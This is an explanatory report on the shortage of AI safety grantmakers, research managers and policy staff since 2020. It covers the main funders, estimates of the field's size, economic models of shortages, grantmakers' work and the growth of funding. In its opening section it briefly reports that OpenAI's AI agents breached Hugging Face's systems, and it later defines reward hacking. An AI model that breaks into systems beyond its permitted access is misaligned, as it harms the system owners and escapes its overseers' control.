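# The shortage of grantmakers, research managers and policy staff in AI safety since 2020

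## Who funds and runs AI safety work, and what counts as a shortage of staff?

AI safety is technical, policy and organisational work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes experiments on what AI models can do, and AI governance, which tries to shape the laws, standards and company rules that apply to them. AI companies, universities and governments employ many of the people who do this work, and philanthropists pay for much of the rest through grants to nonprofits. For years, funders and nonprofits have said that they cannot hire enough people to assess grants, manage researchers or work on policy, although many people apply. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by a shortage and on the state of a small labour market that nobody measures well.

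### From a donor to a researcher

After OpenAI's AI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

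Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mostly gives away other people's money. Its main source is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A grantmaker works between such donors and groups like Redwood, finding, investigating and recommending grants for a foundation, fund or donor. The grantmaker reads the plan and the budget, questions people who know the work, and writes a recommendation for senior colleagues to approve or reject. Some grants begin without an applicant. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser 2026), an appeal for applicants to Coefficient's AI teams, describes staff who identify a gap in the field and then recruit a founder to fill it.

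An organisation's leaders spend its grants on salaries, computing time and rent. Research managers help researchers plan, finish and communicate their work, often without setting its scientific direction. They ask whether a plan is workable and notice when a project has stalled. In a small group the lead scientist may also do this job, while larger groups and training programmes hire for it separately.

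If the same money had gone to a think tank, it would have paid people in policy roles. A policy role is a job shaping rules or public decisions on AI, whether in a government, think tank, advocacy group or AI company. People in these roles may write briefings for legislators, comments on draft laws or testing standards. Philanthropy funds only some of them, since taxpayers pay civil servants and AI companies pay their own policy staff.

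A staff shortage at any step can delay spending. If nobody has time to investigate a grant, the donor's money goes unspent, and an organisation without managers may be unable to take on more researchers even if it has the money to pay them.

### The main funders

The philanthropic side of the field depends on a short list of institutions, most of them small by headcount.

- Coefficient Giving spends mainly Good Ventures' money, in the neighbourhood of $1 billion on AI in 2026 by Muehlhauser's forecast, and advises dozens of other donors.
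- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs an AI programme of its own.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose best-known backer is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, hires people for a month or two at a time to assess applicants.
- The Long-Term Future Fund takes applications all year round and often supports individuals and very small projects.
- Astralis Foundation is a newer and smaller grantmaking foundation.
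- Macroscopic Ventures makes investments as well as grants.
- Schmidt Sciences, the science funder of Wendy Schmidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, supports academic research on AI safety.
- Government institutes do much of their work with their own staff, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does when it tests models. The UK's AI Security Institute also funds outside researchers.

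Newer donors are coming from the AI companies. Anthropic had sold shares to the public by late November 2026, and KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. That pledge is to charity in general, and nobody yet knows how much will go to AI safety. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, also lists the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI companies as donors, and suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI too. If so, a crash in AI shares would reduce the wealth of most of the field's donors at once.

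Many of these funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Coefficient has long been associated with it, the Long-Term Future Fund is one of the movement's own funds, and Muehlhauser's appeal appeared on its online forum. The field as a whole has much looser ties, and a government tester or a university computer scientist can spend a career on AI safety without any contact with the movement. People who worry about AI also belong to different camps. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies.

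### How many people work in the field

Estimates run from a few hundred people to a few thousand, largely because they count different things.

The most specific estimate of the field's size in 2026 is a rough 1,400 full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount split among part-time staff. It comes from a commenter on Muehlhauser's essay, who assumed exponential growth from counts of roughly 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in September 2025, or about 40% a year. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, because the 2025 count had missed staff at AI companies and academics whose research bears on safety. The 2025 count could also be too high, since it relied on guesses about how much of a broad institute's staff works on AI safety.

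80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, offers a looser and larger number in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which puts the people who focus on the most important challenges from AI at "only a few thousand". The article uses the figure to argue that more readers should join them, so 80,000 Hours has no obvious motive to inflate it. At the low end, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. This rough estimate concerns staffing at the AI companies, so it cannot stand for the whole field.

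Publication counts suggest that people outside the dedicated organisations also work on AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that AI safety papers at a set of research conferences rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Some 97% of the safety papers appeared at mainstream venues and only 63 at conferences devoted to ethics. Papers are a poor proxy for jobs, because one paper can have many authors and most of them may work on other things the rest of the year. Still, given this growth, the dedicated organisations are unlikely to employ everyone with relevant skills. The most defensible estimate seems to be a few thousand full-time workers, plus a larger number of researchers who contribute occasionally. An employer who recruits only from the dedicated organisations will find candidates scarcer than one who also considers those researchers.

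### What economists mean by a shortage

In the 1950s, Americans worried about a lack of engineers and scientists. In *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958), economists at the research institute RAND, asked whether there was a shortage and in what sense there could be one. In the textbook definition, a shortage exists when demand exceeds supply at the going wage. Employers who cannot fill their vacancies raise pay, which attracts more workers and leads some employers to seek fewer, until the shortage disappears.

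Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, showed that a shortage can last for as long as demand keeps growing. In the model for a single occupation, let X be the shortage, meaning the number of workers employers want at today's wage minus the number willing to take the jobs. Pay rises at a rate of kX a year. Each unit of extra pay reduces the shortage by s workers, while growing demand adds e workers to it a year. The shortage therefore changes by e − skX a year. Starting from zero, it grows toward e/(sk) and then stays near that level.

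Suppose demand grows by 10 posts a year, each extra $1,000 in annual salary reduces the shortage by one post, and employers raise salaries by $500 a year for each unfilled post. The shortage settles at 20 posts, while salaries rise by $10,000 a year. If employers react twice as fast, raising salaries by $1,000 a year for each unfilled post, the shortage settles at 10 posts and salaries still rise by $10,000 a year. Reacting slowly therefore makes the shortage larger without slowing the yearly rise in pay. A nonprofit that bases salaries on the budget in last year's grant application is likely to react slowly.

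Arrow's full model has many linked markets, because an engineer can often do a physicist's job and vice versa. When pay rises in one market, it draws workers from the others, where pay then tends to rise even if demand has not grown. AI safety fits this model well, because a person who could manage researchers at a nonprofit can often do research at an AI company. Hiring by the companies can therefore leave a nonprofit with no candidates. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, applied the same idea of a dynamic shortage to engineers and scientists.

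Later economists have found such shortages hard to prove. Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, define a shortage as a lasting excess of demand for workers over supply, at the prevailing wage and working conditions, in a particular place and time. Even a healthy market has some vacancies, and they found no precise line between a tight market and a shortage. They chose four occupations because of press reports or earlier signs of a shortage: home care workers, pharmacists, physical therapists and special education teachers. They found no shortage in any of them, probably in part because they did the research during a deep recession.

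### What "talent-constrained" means

People in AI safety usually call a field talent-constrained when one more suitable person would help it more than a donation of the money needed to employ that person. This definition does not include vacancies or the going wage.

Muehlhauser makes this kind of case for hiring new grantmakers. He estimates that a recruit at Coefficient would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without the recruit, that money would usually go unspent for another year. It would still be available later, so the hire is worth less than $30 million, and how much less depends on what would otherwise happen to the money. If a year's delay would reduce the good the grants do by a tenth, the hire is worth about $3 million, still far more than a salary. But if existing colleagues could make nearly the same grants with a little extra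 effort, the hire is worth almost nothing.

Either kind of shortage can exist without the other. An organisation that pays badly may have posts open for months, which is a shortage at its going wage, but a larger grant would let it raise pay and fill them. A field with no posts on offer might gain more from one able founder than from another million dollars. This second case is close to Arrow and Capron's "social demand shortage", which Barnow and colleagues describe as a market that clears but supplies fewer workers than society would like. In AI safety, the funders' judgement of what the world needs takes the place of society's wishes, so a critic who doubts that judgement has no reason to accept that this kind of shortage exists.

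A field can also stop being talent-constrained without training anyone, if money becomes the main limit instead. In 2023, *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* described this happening in alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Grantmakers had said for some years that they lacked good people and projects to fund. According to the essay, which relied largely on word of mouth, money became the limit within a month or two.

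### The signs of a shortage

No official statistics cover jobs this narrow, so outsiders have to infer a shortage from indirect signs. The most direct is that jobs stay vacant for a long time. Unspent money and good proposals that nobody has time to read are signs specific to grantmaking. An economist would first check whether pay is rising. Barnow and colleagues add that employers who are truly short of staff advertise more widely, lower the minimum qualifications, train people themselves, contract work out or turn work down.

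Muehlhauser reports several of these signs at Coefficient. Hiring rounds routinely close with fewer hires than planned, and the 2026 round stayed open longer because too few people had applied. Coefficient also closed a request for proposals, a public call for applications on chosen topics, to free staff for work on new organisations. His essay gives no figures on pay. These reports come from an employer that was recruiting, and each sign has another possible explanation. A post can stay open because the employer is choosy, and money can go unspent because the funder is cautious. An applicant who commented on the essay suspected that Coefficient had extended its deadline so that it could reject more people and look more selective. Nothing on the page supports this, but it suggests that some applicants have little trust in such announcements.

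Past warnings about shortages of scientists and engineers are another reason to ask for evidence. A 2019 article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes a recurring cycle in which leaders in industry or government raise an alarm, often exaggerating the problem, and more money and training places follow. The boom then ends, leaving more qualified people than jobs.

### How a crowd of applicants and a shortage can coexist

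An employer who receives many applications may still face a shortage. One person may apply for twenty posts, so application totals can overstate the number of candidates. Each added requirement also reduces the number who qualify. If 500 people apply for a job with three unrelated requirements, and one in eight applicants meets each requirement, on average only about one will meet all three. In AI safety, one requirement is often context, meaning a working knowledge of the field's people, organisations and debates, which people mostly learn by being among them. Higher pay will quickly attract more applicants, but they cannot acquire context as quickly. Barnow and colleagues make a related point about official job categories, which group all programmers together when an employer wants one who knows a particular language.

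The same applicant replied in a comment that Coefficient must get at least ten qualified people for each post, and that an organisation is not talent-constrained if it leaves a vital job empty because candidates lack some subjective "fit". The disagreement is about the hiring bar, the lowest standard at which an organisation will make an offer instead of leaving a post empty. If the best rejected candidate would have done the job nearly as well as the last person hired, the applicant is right and the employer has created its own shortage. Muehlhauser believes that the quality of candidates drops steeply. He writes that when a strong candidate turns Coefficient down, the result is often one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly worse one. Neither side can easily prove its case, because nobody sees how the rejected candidates would have done in the post.

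A shortage in one role can also worsen a shortage in another. Muehlhauser says that generalist grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university, but that his team can hire only so many before it needs more experienced managers to supervise them. An employer may then reject a capable graduate because it cannot find a manager.

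## What does an AI safety grantmaker do, and what skills does the job need?

AI safety grantmakers assess and reshape proposals that applicants send in (passive grantmaking). They also decide what work is missing and create it, for example by recruiting a founder for a new organisation (active grantmaking). The most detailed public accounts of the job come from current and former staff of Coefficient Giving, which was hiring when it published several of them. Smaller funders may follow fewer steps.

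### From first contact to renewal

A grant usually goes through five stages, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. First, a grantmaker talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. A sceptical colleague can stop the process here, before the applicant has to supply much detail. Grantmakers sometimes skip this stage, most often because the applicant has already sent a proposal through an open call or because the grant renews an earlier one of similar size. Some senior staff can also spend a small budget without the standard approval.

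The second stage, the investigation, typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually need four to six months. The grantmaker asks what the applicant wants to do, why it would matter, what might go wrong, and what the applicant would do with a larger or smaller grant.

Grantmakers don't have time to check everything, so Trevor Levin, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, tries to ask early which piece of evidence would be most likely to change the decision. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), which interviews three grantmakers, Levin gives the example of a proposal that looks weak but comes from an unfamiliar area, where a fifteen-minute call with the right expert may settle the matter. If the main worry is that a project leader has too many commitments, Levin talks to the leader and listens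 for how carefully they have thought about the ways the project could fail.

Chris Bakerlee, a biosecurity grantmaker in the same division, describes one investigation. ERA, which runs research fellowships, proposed a new one on the overlap between AI and biology, an area it believed was badly short of talent. Bakerlee tested that belief, asked colleagues about ERA's record, considered how the programme might do harm, requested more information and suggested changes to its structure. The process took slightly less than two months from proposal to grant.

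In the third stage, the grantmaker sends a longer write-up to a manager and to senior leaders, who often decide within a week or two. The leaders sometimes ask for changes, such as a narrower project or money for an extra hire, which the grantmaker takes back to the applicant. Their approval is effectively final, since more than 99.5% of the grants approved at this stage have been paid. Most of the exceptions were grants that the grantee asked to cancel or postpone.

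An important part of the job is writing up a grant to explain it to the people who approve it, and to argue for it. Julian Hazell, who left Coefficient's AI governance team in early 2026 after two and a half years as a grantmaker, points out that a grant can look obviously good to someone who has spent months on one part of the field, but a chief executive with many other duties may not see why.

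The fourth stage is mostly legal and financial. Coefficient Giving recommends the grant to a separate body that holds the money, such as the Good Ventures foundation, and that body does its own legal checks. In 2024 the median time from formal approval to payment was 22 days for individuals and for American nonprofits other than universities, and 76 days for universities abroad. An American nonprofit with a straightforward proposal might wait two to just over four months from when the investigation starts to when the money arrives.

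After the money arrives, the grantmaker commonly checks in every six months by phone or with a form. Coefficient does not ask for formal written reports unless the law requires them. As the grant nears its end, the grantmaker investigates eligible grantees again, concentrating on progress since the last investigation. Some renewals take very little time. Others take longer because the grantmaker uses them to encourage expansion or to help with an important hire, according to a Coefficient grantmaker who commented on Muehlhauser's appeal for applicants. Elsewhere in the organisation, the farm animal welfare team often pays for one more year when it decides against renewing a grant.

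### What a grantmaker can change

Hazell thinks many people don't realise that passive grantmakers can change a proposal as well as accept or reject it. A grantmaker can ask for a budget that expands one part of the plan and shrinks another, make the grant longer or shorter than the applicant wanted, or make the second half of the money depend on reaching milestones. They can also question the theory of change, meaning the steps by which the work is supposed to reduce risk, or suggest hiring for a role the applicant had not considered. For example, a group that asks for $400,000 over two years for research and a newsletter might get $500,000 for research alone, with half paid after the first results.

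Applicants can't easily refuse such suggestions. Christians for Impact's *Should you be a Christian Grantmaker?* (2024), which draws heavily on a job profile by the careers adviser Probably Good, warns that many foundations try to help their grantees but end up preventing them from acting on their own expertise.

Sometimes a grantmaker's main contribution is to ask for a bigger plan. Around late 2024, Jason Gross asked Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on Coefficient's technical AI safety team, for $10,000 to cover an experiment's computing costs. By Mendel's account, the two spoke a few times and he encouraged Gross to think bigger. Rajashree Agrawal joined the conversations, which ended in a $1 million grant to try to found something ambitious in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification. Mendel hoped the work would strengthen defences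 against misuse of AI and reduce reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score without doing the intended task.

Gross and Agrawal eventually founded Theorem, the first start-up in formal software verification to enter the accelerator Y Combinator. It then raised money at one of the highest valuations in its cohort.

Mendel tells this story to show that grantmakers do more than settle borderline cases. Whether it shows this depends mainly on whether the founders would have aimed so high anyway, and both say that is very unlikely. They are best placed to know, although founders also have reason to be generous about an early backer. The valuation is weaker evidence, because investors pay for expected profits and a company can become valuable without making AI any safer.

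Coefficient's best-known early grant was smaller: $250,000 in 2019 for what its chief executive, Alexander Berger, describes as a side project of some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The students wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a fellowship in which newcomers do research under a mentor. The first MATS cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, admits 4–7% of applicants, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The 80% figure overstates the programme's effect, because a programme this selective will admit some people who would have got those jobs anyway. Still, few people in 2019 could have predicted that a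 student project would achieve anything close to this.

Coefficient's own staff chose both examples. The organisation has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, according to Muehlhauser, so two successes are almost no evidence of how the average grant turned out. Funders rarely describe the grants that achieved little. Hazell says many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to publish, so outsiders have to take them on trust. Failures tend to come up when critics raise them. One commenter on Muehlhauser's essay thought Coefficient's grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and wanted a public discussion of what had gone wrong. Results from a random sample of old grants would be better evidence than any of these cases.

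### Creating a project that nobody has proposed

Active grantmaking starts with finding a gap in the field. Abbey Chaver, a former product manager who joined Coefficient, began by listing the kinds of security research that seemed most necessary for AI to go well, then estimated how many people were working on each to see where the need was most pressing. Coefficient's appeal *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* gives examples of gaps that draw no promising applications, including policy work in important but neglected countries and projects to improve model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI model should behave. Muehlhauser also mentions the need for a credible scorecard of AI companies and more outside auditors with specialist skills.

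Next, the grantmaker may write a proposal for an organisation that does not exist yet and explain the problem it would work on. In *Day in the Life*, Chaver describes asking what has to happen first, whose support the project needs, and how to tell whether it has reached its goal.

The grantmaker then looks for a founder by meeting people with the right background, most of whom already have jobs, and trying to persuade them to start something. Muehlhauser concedes that founders are scarce too, but thinks grantmakers find more of them when they spend more time searching. Much of his team's success so far has come from people outside its immediate networks.

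Once a founder agrees, the grantmaker helps start the project. Besides money, a new organisation needs early staff, introductions and somebody to argue with about strategy.

Grantmakers can use the same methods without creating a new organisation, by persuading an existing grantee to take on a neglected problem. Chaver worked with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of pressing problems in information security, and Heron set up new programmes to address them. Funders can also design a request for proposals (RFP), which is somewhere between active and passive work. Mendel spends most of the week trying to get better proposals, including by writing RFPs and pitching research topics to promising researchers.

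An active grant can also be very small. In 2026 Bakerlee asked a contact at another organisation if they had met anyone interesting at a recent event. The contact mentioned a master's graduate in Europe whose expertise interested the biosecurity team. The graduate had not applied for anything, but after one conversation and a couple of reference checks, Bakerlee recommended several months of full support so that they could leave their job and move into biosecurity.

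Muehlhauser says that creating organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing grants or answering applications. He expected that most of the new staff time from the 2026 hiring round, at least on his team, would probably go to active grantmaking and the strategy behind it. The case for hiring more grantmakers therefore depends heavily on whether active grantmaking works.

Some people who replied to him doubted that it does. One called this the key question about the value of extra grantmakers and had seen no evidence that would justify confidence. Another, who had done some work helping new organisations to start, thought it usually better to found one yourself than to get other people to found a couple. The commenter argued that it is hard to convey a vision and to find anyone talented enough who is not already doing something equally good. Muehlhauser reports "strong success"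 but does not list the organisations or what they have achieved, so outsiders have little more than a few anecdotes to judge by.

### The rest of the week

Hazell guesses that he spent about a third of his time at Coefficient on work other than grants, though he warns that his colleagues' experience may have been very different. He advised grantees on strategy, wrote memos on what the team should fund, helped hire and train other grantmakers, and introduced people who might work well together. Grantmakers also meet other funders, suggest candidates for their grantees' vacancies, and bring grantees together to discuss questions such as which AI policies are the year's most important.

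*Day in the Life* describes a similarly mixed day for Levin, a recent Tuesday. It began with a short meeting with a manager and then an hour-long call with an applicant for a large grant. Levin spent a couple of hours on email and messages, many of them requests for an opinion on a proposal or for a suitable job candidate. After lunch, Levin talked to an outside funder about investigating something together, agreed with a grantee on what would count as success, and spent two hours finishing a write-up. Investigating and writing up particular grants took about three hours in total. Bakerlee may have six to twelve investigations open at a time, and gives some more attention than others.

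### The skills and where the job uses them

Hazell names five traits of a good grantmaker. The accounts above show where each of them matters.

| Skill | Task that needs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting gaps | Deciding which missing project to create | Chaver's estimate of how many people work on each kind of AI security research |
| Breadth | Comparing proposals from different parts of the field | Bakerlee's six to twelve open investigations |
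| Judging people | Deciding whether this team can carry out this plan | Levin's conversations with overstretched project leaders |
| Initiative | Recruiting founders and designing new programmes | Bakerlee's grant to a graduate who had not applied |
| Clear written reasoning | Persuading the leaders who approve grants | Levin's two hours on a write-up |

These skills are of limited use without knowledge of the field. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking*, a review of the career, lists four kinds: an overview of who is doing what, a theory of how the problem could be solved, a network of people who will pick up the phone, and enough technical knowledge to spot errors in a proposal. The required technical level varies by team. Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement from late 2025, asks for people who can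 judge whether a research proposal is feasible and new. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, the advertisement for the 2026 round in governance, biosecurity and related work, states that applicants need not be able to replicate a technical paper. ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risks.)

A grantmaker who cannot assess research can sometimes rely on knowing whose opinion to trust. Christians for Impact treats this as a real alternative to doing the analysis oneself. This is hard for newcomers, who do not yet know which experts are reliable or which are friends of the applicant.

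Readers who wonder whether they would be good at grantmaking can try a simple test that 80,000 Hours recommends. They read a few of the grant write-ups that some funds publish and work out what they would ask each grantee before funding a second year.

### The drawbacks

People who care about AI safety often like to think about one question for a long time, which grantmaking rarely allows. Hazell found that a grantmaker may know one or two areas well but has to rely on other people's judgement for much of the rest. The work is also mostly invisible compared with a researcher's papers, because few people outside the funder will ever learn who found a good grant. Mendel, who used to think mostly about abstract mathematics, does not expect to publish any papers in the foreseeable future.

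Control over funding changes how people behave towards a grantmaker. Hazell met some dishonest applicants, though fewer than he had expected. A carelessly worded email from a grantmaker can also affect an applicant more than the grantmaker intended. Flattery may be the bigger problem. Christians for Impact points out that most of the people a grantmaker meets have an incentive to give positive feedback. Since the results of a grant may also take years to appear, a grantmaker with poor judgement can go for a long time without finding out.

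Grantmakers also have to turn people down. Hazell found this hardest when the proposal might have been good enough but the team lacked the time to investigate it. Sometimes the grantmaker likes a proposal but the donor does not want to fund that kind of work. Active grantmaking can also be frustrating because nobody sets the tasks, and a person who needs clear instructions can spend weeks without making progress.

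People who stay in the job describe it more warmly. Chaver finds the days energising, and Mendel enjoys them more than expected. Both said this while their teams were recruiting. But Hazell, who had already left Coefficient, also liked grantmaking enough to take another job in it, at Astralis Foundation.

### How much experience is enough?

Careers advisers tend to see grantmaking as a job for later in a career. 80,000 Hours gives the example of working in technical AI safety, becoming a manager at an AI company and then perhaps moving to a funder. It considers starting in a junior post at a foundation harder. Christians for Impact says grantmaking often makes little sense as an early choice, because foundations hire experienced people for any post with real influence. Junior staff may find that few senior posts open up and that promotion does not lead to them.

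OllieRodriguez (2022), a former grantmaker at what is now Longview Philanthropy, made the fullest case for waiting in *Grantmaking is more like a skill than a path*. The post recalled a student who hoped to make AI safety grants but, when asked about different approaches to alignment, said they were more of a "people person". OllieRodriguez thought this could be a serious mistake, because nobody can choose well among research projects without understanding the problem they address. OllieRodriguez had moved to a different role at Longview mainly because they knew too little to assess proposals in most of the areas it funded.

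These advisers partly rely on each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. 80,000 Hours saw a draft of the essay, put more emphasis on gaining expertise first, and copied the essay's four kinds of knowledge into its own review. Better support came from a commenter who was designing a training course for grantmakers, had spoken to about 20 of them in different fields, and found that they broadly shared the view. But much of this advice concerns foundations in general, and Christians for Impact says many of its broad statements don't apply to Coefficient, which it calls by its old name.

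Muehlhauser disagrees with the advisers about generalist posts on his own team. He names four people, including Levin and Hazell, whom Coefficient hired straight from a first degree or during or just after graduate school. Within 18 months, he writes, all four had moved large amounts of money and contributed to the team's strategy. The amounts show that Coefficient trusted them, but not how well they spent the money. Before joining, Levin had also worked in policy at a housing nonprofit, then paused a graduate degree to spend most of a year on AI safety outreach at universities. This short career gave Levin some of the context that a typical graduate lacks.

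Hazell did not think grantmakers needed to be senior, though at first he seemed to agree with the careers advisers. When a reader asked why funders did not simply hire some of the many bright young people who wanted to work for them, he replied that the scarcer people were "relatively senior", had perhaps "6+ years of work experience", and could manage others and build teams. The reader later quoted this as if it were a job requirement and complained that advertisements ought to mention it. Hazell then clarified, in a comment on Muehlhauser's essay, that he meant senior people were harder to find, partly because teams need them as managers. He also thought that being bright and young was not enough, since many such candidates lacked several of the traits he considered important.

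A graduate can do the job, but a team also needs managers to supervise newcomers. If each manager can supervise four, a team with two managers has room for eight, however many good graduates apply. Muehlhauser and Hazell agree on this point.

Coefficient Giving's late-2025 advertisement for its technical team asked for roughly six months to two years of relevant experience at the most junior level, which could include a master's degree in alignment research or time in a mentorship programme. The middle level typically called for two to four years, and the top level for five or more. People with careers in other fields could qualify with less. For example, a candidate for the middle level with three years of other professional work was expected to have only six months to two years in AI safety.

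Coefficient Giving's 2026 advertisement for its governance and biosecurity teams set no minimum years of experience for grantmakers. A copy on the job board Jobgether, headed *Grantmakers & Senior Generalists, Global Catastrophic Risks*, carries the label "Senior (5-10 years)", which does not appear in Coefficient's own text and may have put some people off. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, with a deadline in August 2026, invited applicants from "early-career to very senior", but wanted people who already knew the AI policy world in Washington. Longview's *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)*, from 2025, offered the job at Programme Associate or Programme Officer level, depending on experience.

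Specialist posts have different requirements. In its January 2026 posting for *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications*, Coefficient Giving asked for at least five years in communications or campaigning for a program officer and at least ten for a senior program officer. It preferred familiarity with AI but did not require it, and it required no grantmaking experience. Outside the dedicated AI safety funders, the OpenAI Foundation is looking for a *Program Director, Catalytic Deployment* with ten or more years of leadership in nonprofits, philanthropy or government.

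Advertisements show who may apply, but a rejection email from the 2026 round, which an applicant posted under Muehlhauser's essay, gives a better idea of who gets hired. It listed three things that had helped candidates stand out: earlier involvement in AI safety, biosecurity or a neighbouring field, good ideas for projects to fund, and a strong written assignment. Years of work experience were not on the list. By those criteria, a recent graduate who has spent a year organising AI safety courses could well beat somebody with a decade at a health foundation.

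## How have the money and the number of grantmakers changed since 2020?

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The number of people choosing the grants has grown far less. Coefficient's technical AI safety team had three full-time members in early 2021 and lost all three that year. In late 2025 it had three grant investigators and was giving away at least six times as much money.

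### The 2021 departures

Around 2020, Nick Beckstead began leading that team, managing Daniel Dewey and Catherine Olsson, while Asya Bergal worked on it half-time. Beckstead, Dewey and Olsson left for other jobs in 2021, and for a while nobody was in charge. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of what was then Open Philanthropy, handled the larger grants, such as those to Redwood Research, and Bergal handled the smaller ones. Karnofsky then moved to other work, and Bergal went full-time into what Open Philanthropy calls capacity building, or grants that bring people and organisations into the field. Ajeya Cotra, until then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, began making technical grants in October 2022.

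Cotra published this history a year later and added that Open Philanthropy made about $25 million of technical grants in 2022, considerably more than in any of the several years before, although fewer people were working on the grants.

One likely reason is that by then more organisations could make use of a large grant. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls that a lack of talent and clear strategy held back the funder's early work on AI safety. A senior person can also approve a few large grants in the time a team would spend on dozens of small ones. The departures may still have done harm, because a yearly total leaves out the proposals that nobody had time to investigate.

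### FTX and the emergency grants

For most of 2022 the field had a second very large donor, the FTX Future Fund. It launched in February and gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, some of it through outsiders who made grants on their own judgement. FTX collapsed that November, and Bankman-Fried was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud, as KQED notes.

By then some people had left their jobs to start projects with the money. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum later guessed, from memory, that perhaps hundreds had made hard-to-reverse career moves that they regretted once the fund was gone. Such regrets are plausible, because more people were then competing for roughly the earlier level of funding, so the remaining funders could demand more of each proposal.

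Cotra, who was responsible for technical grants at the field's largest funder, had been making grants for only a few weeks when FTX failed. She was soon working full-time on emergency grants to people and organisations that had relied on the Future Fund. This left her little time to look for new grants for about three months, until normal work resumed around late January 2023.

The collapse also seems to have led Open Philanthropy to do more of this work. Berger's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) describes a "chaotic macro environment" that prompted the organisation to revise its priorities and expand its work on global catastrophic risks.

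Some alignment grantmakers said in 2023 that money had become their main limit, while Cotra said that autumn that Open Philanthropy's teams lacked staff. Both could be right, since a small fund that has run out of money cannot spend money held by Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main donor.

### The 2023 hiring round

On 29 September 2023 Open Philanthropy advertised more than 20 posts across its teams working on catastrophic risks. About two weeks later its staff answered questions from possible applicants online. By then Cotra's team had added posts for an executive assistant, a research associate and a specialist in one branch of technical safety. Cotra wrote that all the catastrophic-risk teams were "heavily capacity constrained" and that hers was probably the most constrained.

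A reader asked why the hiring round had not happened six months or a year earlier. Cotra replied that she had been a grantmaker for less than a year and had spent the first months on the FTX grants. She had then hired one person through a private round, which takes far less organising than a public one. Her answer suggests that a shortage of grantmakers can last partly because the few people who make the grants would also have to run the hiring, so a team that badly needs staff may put off looking for them.

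Cotra thought that with more staff, technical grants could "pretty readily double or more" from about $25 million a year. They came to about $46 million in 2024, close to the doubling she thought possible. According to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), Open Philanthropy as a whole grew from just over 100 people to nearly 150 during 2024. But a search for a senior outsider with long experience of technical AI safety failed. Peter Favaloro took over the technical grants late that year, when Cotra moved to tracking AI progress and planning for its possible consequences.

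### Why Open Philanthropy spent slowly in 2024

Berger wrote that the 2024 rate of spending on technical safety "was too slow" and that the organisation was now "playing catchup". People who argue that the field lacks grantmakers often cite this admission, because one reason Berger gave was difficulty hiring qualified senior staff.

They less often mention that Open Philanthropy had also been disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants. Berger thought it had been slow to notice that better AI models were making such research more useful. A funder that doubts the value of a kind of work will spend little on it, however many grantmakers it employs. Outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed to the delay, so the 2024 figure is weaker evidence of a staff shortage than it first appears.

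A better example in the same review is information security at AI companies, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, because Open Philanthropy already wanted to work on it. The organisation recognised early that the subject mattered, but for several years nobody on its staff was clearly responsible for it. Berger thought Open Philanthropy had probably been too slow to hire someone for it.

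### From $46 million to $157 million

In early 2025 the technical team published a request for proposals and planned to spend at least $40 million through it. By the end of the year the team had made more than 200 technical grants, totaling $157 million.

Jake Mendel, one of the team's three grant investigators that November, explained that the team had tripled its headcount in a year and made about three times as many grants. He thought the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. If so, the team had not been running out of good projects when it was spending less.

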